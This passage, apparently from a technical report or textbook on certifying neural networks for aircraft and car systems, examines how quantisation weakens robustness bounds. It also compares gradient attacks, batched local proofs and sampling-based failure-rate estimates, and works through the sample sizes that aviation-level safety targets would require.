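Aircraft and car computers often use quantised networks, which store weights and intermediate values as small integers, typically 8-bit. Quantisation can invalidate a bound proved for the original network. EASA's objective IMP-06 addresses this kind of change.

Rounding the weights is easier to handle because it produces another network with fixed weights, and the developer can multiply its layer norms as before. Rounding the inputs and intermediate values is harder because the output then changes in steps instead of smoothly.

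In the brake example, the command rises with a slope of 20, so δ = 0.01 gives ε = 0.2. Suppose the car rounds the closing speed x to one of 256 levels. Each step is 1/255, so on the ramp the command jumps by 20/255, or about 0.078, from one level to the next. Two speeds 0.01 apart can end up three levels apart, which raises ε from 0.2 to 0.235. But for δ = 0.0001, ε rises from 0.002 to 0.078, almost forty times its original value. Quantisation therefore weakens guarantees most for very small perturbations, and has little effect when δ is much larger than a rounding step.

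A deep network rounds at every layer, and later layers can enlarge the errors. Murray's worst-case method could not prove any test image robust with 16-bit floating-point numbers, because the allowance E had grown larger than the leads. The networks themselves were not necessarily fragile. Integer hardware may be easier to analyse, because it can add up products exactly and round only when it rescales the result.

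A developer who proves a bound before quantising the network has to add the 2τ allowance described earlier for converted networks, and should check that the total stays within the required ε before choosing the hardware. Proving the bound for the integer network itself makes the allowance unnecessary.

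## Estimates of global robustness from samples

If a network is too large for a global proof, its developer can still test it on millions of inputs. The strength of this evidence depends on how the developer chose the inputs and what they checked at each one.

| Evidence | What the developer does | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Searches near each input in a dataset for the largest output change | The true ε is at least as large as the biggest change found |
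| Repeated local proofs | Proves local robustness at many inputs | The network is robust at those inputs; if they are a random sample, all but a small share of inputs are too |
| Random perturbations | Adds random noise to random inputs and counts failures | The failure rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence, for inputs and noise drawn in the same way |

None of these gives an upper limit on ε for the whole domain, which is what the cruise-control proof needed.

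### Attacks that start from a dataset

Most attacks use the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a slight increase in each input value. Wang and colleagues used projected gradient descent on their digit networks. This method starts from an image in the dataset and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that changes the output most. It returns any pixel that has moved further than δ to that limit, then recalculates the gradient and takes another step. The largest output change found over all the images is a lower bound on ε, because two actual inputs produce it.

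A successful attack can refute a robustness claim, but a failed attack does not prove the claim true. In the brake example, an attack that starts at x = 0.495 with δ = 0.01 finds no change, because the slope there is zero and gives it no direction to move in. Yet raising x to 0.505 changes the command by 0.1. Restarting the attack from random nearby points would find this change when the network has one input, but this method is much less dependable when there are thousands.

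Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how much such searches underestimate the highest lead that a permitted change can overturn. Their verifier found overturned leads 9.2 times as high as those found by a search based on a dataset, and 25.6 times as high as those found by a search based on random inputs. In one test of whether blacking out a square could turn a "2" into a "3", sampling put the lead needed for safety at a third of its true value. A developer who relied on that estimate would trust some predictions that the square can overturn. Part of the gap may be harmless, since the verifier also considers meaningless images.

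### Local proofs for many inputs

A local proof covers every change of up to δ to its input, so no attack within that bound can succeed there. The drawback is computing time, which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) reduce in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* by proving robustness for several inputs at once.

The program BaVerLy groups images that have the same label and activate similar sets of ReLUs. It calculates ranges for each image separately up to an intermediate layer, then checks the whole group in one calculation from there. Images with quite different pixels often produce similar values in the later layers, so merging them at that point adds little error. If the group fails the check, BaVerLy removes the image that seems responsible, checks it alone and continues with the others. It also learns during the run which group size saves the most time.

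On sets of 100 images with the same label, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than checking one image at a time. In the best case, it cut the running time from 24 hours to 6. The gain was smaller for sets of 100 images with mixed labels, at 1.4 to 2.6 times. The largest network had 7,144 ReLUs, so grouping images speeds up local proofs but does not make them practical for very large networks.

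On a digit network with 5,704 ReLUs, BaVerLy took eight hours to prove all 99 correctly labelled zeros robust to changes of up to 0.03 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that this guarantees nothing about unseen images. But if the 99 images were a random sample of the zeros that the network labels correctly, one could be 95% confident that at least 97% of such zeros are robust. This holds even if an attacker chooses the change, because each proof covers the worst change within that limit. At the same speed, showing with the same confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 are not robust would take 10,000 proofs and about 34 days. Showing that fewer than one in a billion are not robust would take some 28,000 years.

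The share of successful proofs can also make a network look better than it is. On the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, BaVerLy proved robustness for 49 of the 50 that the network labelled correctly. But the network mislabelled the other 50, and the proofs covered only changes of up to about a quarter of one brightness level.

For a network with a numerical output, the developer might take the largest local bound as an estimate of the global ε. This estimate is another lower bound if the local bounds are exact, but it could be too high or too low if they are over-approximations.

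### From worst cases to probabilities

In *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Mangal, Nori and Orso argued that global robustness is too strong a requirement to be practical. They proposed a goal that allows failures on very unlikely pairs of inputs. They argued that such failures may be acceptable in ordinary use, where inputs come from a distribution that no adversary controls.

Mangal, Nori and Orso's algorithm first puts two copies of the network side by side and, as in a proof, uses an over-approximation to find every region where a violation could occur. It then uses importance sampling, which means it samples inside those regions and weights each violation by how likely its inputs are in practice. Without the weighting, concentrating on those regions would inflate the estimate. The researchers had not yet tested the algorithm when they published it.

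Their definition draws both inputs from the real distribution and keeps only pairs within δ of each other. This is hard to apply to images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that even the two closest digits in a standard test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so δ = 0.03 would leave no pairs. Later methods draw one input and add random noise to it to get the second.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) applies this to one input at a time. Failures are usually too rare to count directly, so RoMA extrapolates from a few hundred noisy copies of the input. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these values follow a normal curve, the curve's tail shows how often a wrong label's confidence would exceed a chosen threshold. In one example, the values average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations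 above the average, so roughly 96% of noisy copies stay below it.

The raw values passed the normality test for fewer than 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images. RoMA therefore usually transforms the values first, and returns no result if they still fail the test.

The extrapolation is hard to trust for very rare failures. A few hundred samples can confirm the shape of the curve where the samples fall, but not in the far tail, where only one value in a billion lies. If a steep patch fills a millionth of the neighbourhood, the samples will almost certainly miss it and the fitted curve will not reflect it. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on ACAS Xu networks. That is accurate enough for comparing networks, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a failure probability of one in a billion.

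*gRoMA* averages these local scores over 100 images for each label. On a CIFAR-10 network, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, with an error tolerance of 5 percentage points. The labels differ by much less than this tolerance, and all the aeroplane images showed the same airliner model, the Airbus A320.

The tolerance itself depends on an assumption about the range of possible scores. Given that range, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If scores can be anything from 0 to 1, it takes 738 images to be 95% confident of an error below 5 percentage points. gRoMA uses only 100 because it assumes that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the mean. A few very fragile images missing from the sample could have scores well outside that range.

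### Reaching failures that random noise misses

Li and colleagues, who describe the inputs with a probabilistic program, also estimate failure rates that are far too low to measure by counting failures in random samples. Their program generates handwritten characters in 50 classes. For each character, they estimate the share of random perturbations that change the network's label, and then report how many characters have a share below a chosen limit.

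Li and colleagues use multilevel splitting to reach very rare failures. The method starts with 200 random perturbations of a character and keeps the 20 that bring the network closest to changing its label. It makes random variations of those 20 until it has 200 again, all at least as close to a label change, and repeats. Each round reaches perturbations about ten times rarer, so ten rounds reach about one in ten billion. Because this is slow, they ran it on only 60 characters and used the results to correct quick normal-curve estimates for another 740. The calculation took just under two hours.

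| Limit on the share of perturbations that change the label | Characters within the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁵ | 95.0% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 73.5% |

With about two hours and 100,000 perturbations for each character, plain sampling covered only 25 characters and found no failures for the two stricter limits.

The gap between the first and last rows matters most. For 21.5% of the characters, the estimated share of harmful perturbations is between one in 10¹⁵ and one in 10⁵. Random noise would hardly ever change the label of such a character, but an attacker who follows the gradient may well find a perturbation that does.

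These figures are estimates, and the smallest ones depend heavily on the method. Splitting finds failures by following a gradual fall in the label's lead over other labels, so it can miss a failure region that starts abruptly.

### Accuracy on noisy inputs

Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that such results depend on a limit someone has to choose, and that a looser limit gives a better score. Their alternative, tower robustness, is the probability that a network correctly labels a random input after a random change of up to δ, which amounts to ordinary accuracy on noisy inputs. The name comes from the tower law in probability theory, which lets them average over the noise around each input and then over the inputs.

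To find a lower bound, they test for each image whether the network mislabels at most a share k of its noisy copies. They use an exact binomial test, which lets an image pass wrongly with a probability of at most a. If a share q of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − k)(q − a) / (1 + a)

With k = a = 0.1, the bound cannot exceed 74% even if every image passes. With k = a = 0.01 it can reach 97%. A developer who wants a better figure therefore has to test more strictly, with more noisy copies of each image. (The derivation contains a sign error, and the denominator should be 1 − a. The printed bound is still valid, only more cautious than it needs to be.)

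For CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255, the best of six networks had a lower bound on tower robustness of over 90.6%. It had been trained to be robust to most perturbations rather than all. A network with standard adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%. The order could well be different under attack, which tower robustness does not measure. The bounds are a fair way to compare networks, but a bound of 90.6% still allows almost one error in ten, which is far too many for an aircraft's safety case.

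### How many samples a failure rate needs

Suppose a network fails on a share p of inputs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 random inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion inputs without a failure. A single failure in n inputs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need nearly 60% more inputs to show the same rate.

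One in a billion per operational hour is also the limit that Levy and Katz cite for an "extremely improbable" failure condition, the standard that aviation rules set for catastrophic failures. A network that receives ten inputs a second, like the one in the cruise-control study, processes 36,000 an hour. If every wrong output were catastrophic and all inputs were independent, the rate per input would have to stay below

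10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴

and showing this would take about 10¹⁴ inputs without a failure. The computing is not out of the question, since a cluster that processed a million images a second would finish in three and a half years. The harder part is obtaining 10¹⁴ independent, realistic inputs. They correspond to three billion hours of operation, or 34 years of continuous flying by 10,000 aircraft.

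The number of samples needed also depends heavily on the statistical formula. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set the acceptable failure rate and the developer then show by sampling that the network meets it. They illustrate this with an automatic braking system and a target of 10⁻⁹, but report no measured failure rate. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which for 99% confidence gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. The exact calculation for a sample with no failures gives 4.6 × 10⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but at this target it requires too many samples to be usable.

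Neither assumption behind the figure of 10¹⁴ holds. Most wrong outputs are not catastrophic. One bad distance estimate affects the brakes for a tenth of a second, and the next estimate may correct it. If only one wrong output in a thousand led to an accident, 10¹¹ inputs would be enough. But the developer would need evidence for that ratio, which depends on the whole control loop.

Inputs are not independent either, because successive camera frames show nearly the same scene. Ten minutes of video contain 6,000 frames but perhaps only a few dozen distinct situations, so counting frames overstates n. Failures also cluster in consecutive frames. Suppose a car brakes only after five detections in a row, and the network wrongly detects an obstacle in 1% of frames. If the errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 10⁻¹⁰. But if a low sun causes them, the first error makes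 the next four likely, and the probability could be close to 1%.

Counting hours instead of frames avoids some of this problem, because separate hours are more nearly independent. Treated purely as a sample, the cruise-control simulation under attack at δ = 2/255 provides about 17 hours in which the error never exceeded its budget, which gives an upper limit of roughly 0.18 such failures per hour.

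### Are failure rates the right evidence?

Levy and Katz compare a neural network to a jet engine. Engines sometimes fail, so manufacturers measure how often, and a safety analysis shows that the aircraft can cope with failures at that rate. Levy and Katz want to measure a similar failure rate for networks, and they consider scratched lenses and communication faults more realistic causes of error than an attacker. They also think worst-case methods may be inadequate for certification because they ignore how likely each input is. This objection is serious because a proof can fail on a single unrealistic image, and a regulator learns little from such a failure.

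Sampling works on networks of any size and does not require access to the weights. After updating the network, the developer can run the same test again.

The engine comparison is limited, however, because every copy of a frozen network in the fleet fails on exactly the same inputs. A second engine provides protection because two engines of the same model rarely wear out at the same moment, but a second copy of the network does not protect against these shared failures. Conventional aircraft software also has identical faults in every copy, and DO-178C relies on reviews, traceability and tests for it instead of a measured failure rate.

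A failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Levy and Perl's formula multiplies the failure rate in each condition, such as glare or a scratched lens, by how common the condition is, and adds up the results. Suppose a network fails on 1% of images with glare, and 0.1% of the test images have glare. Glare then contributes 1 failure per 100,000 images. If the operator moves to a sunnier route where 5% of images have glare, the contribution rises to 1 in 2,000, although the network has not changed. The developer can recalculate the overall rate only if glare was tested separately, and no formula can account for a condition that nobody thought to include. Levy and Perl accept that a material shift in conditions invalidates the certificate, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

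In a control loop, the network's commands affect the camera's next images. Retraining can change those commands, so data recorded with the old network may no longer represent the inputs the new one will receive.

The failure rate under random noise is close to irrelevant against an attacker, as the handwritten characters show. Levy and Katz exclude malicious causes from the start, which is reasonable for a sensor that outsiders cannot reach, but much less so for a camera that reads road signs, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign.

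Treating noise and scenes separately reduces the disagreement. Engineers can measure a sensor's noise in a laboratory and then generate as much of it as they like, but they cannot do this with the scenes a vehicle will encounter. Suppose a developer collects 315 independent scenes, runs each with three million samples of measured noise, and sees no failures. The developer can then be 95% confident that in at least 99% of scenes like these, noise causes a failure less than once in a million runs. The test needs under a billion runs, which take about a quarter of an hour at a million runs per second. Extending the claim to 99.9999% of scenes would require three million independent scenes, which faster computers do not provide.
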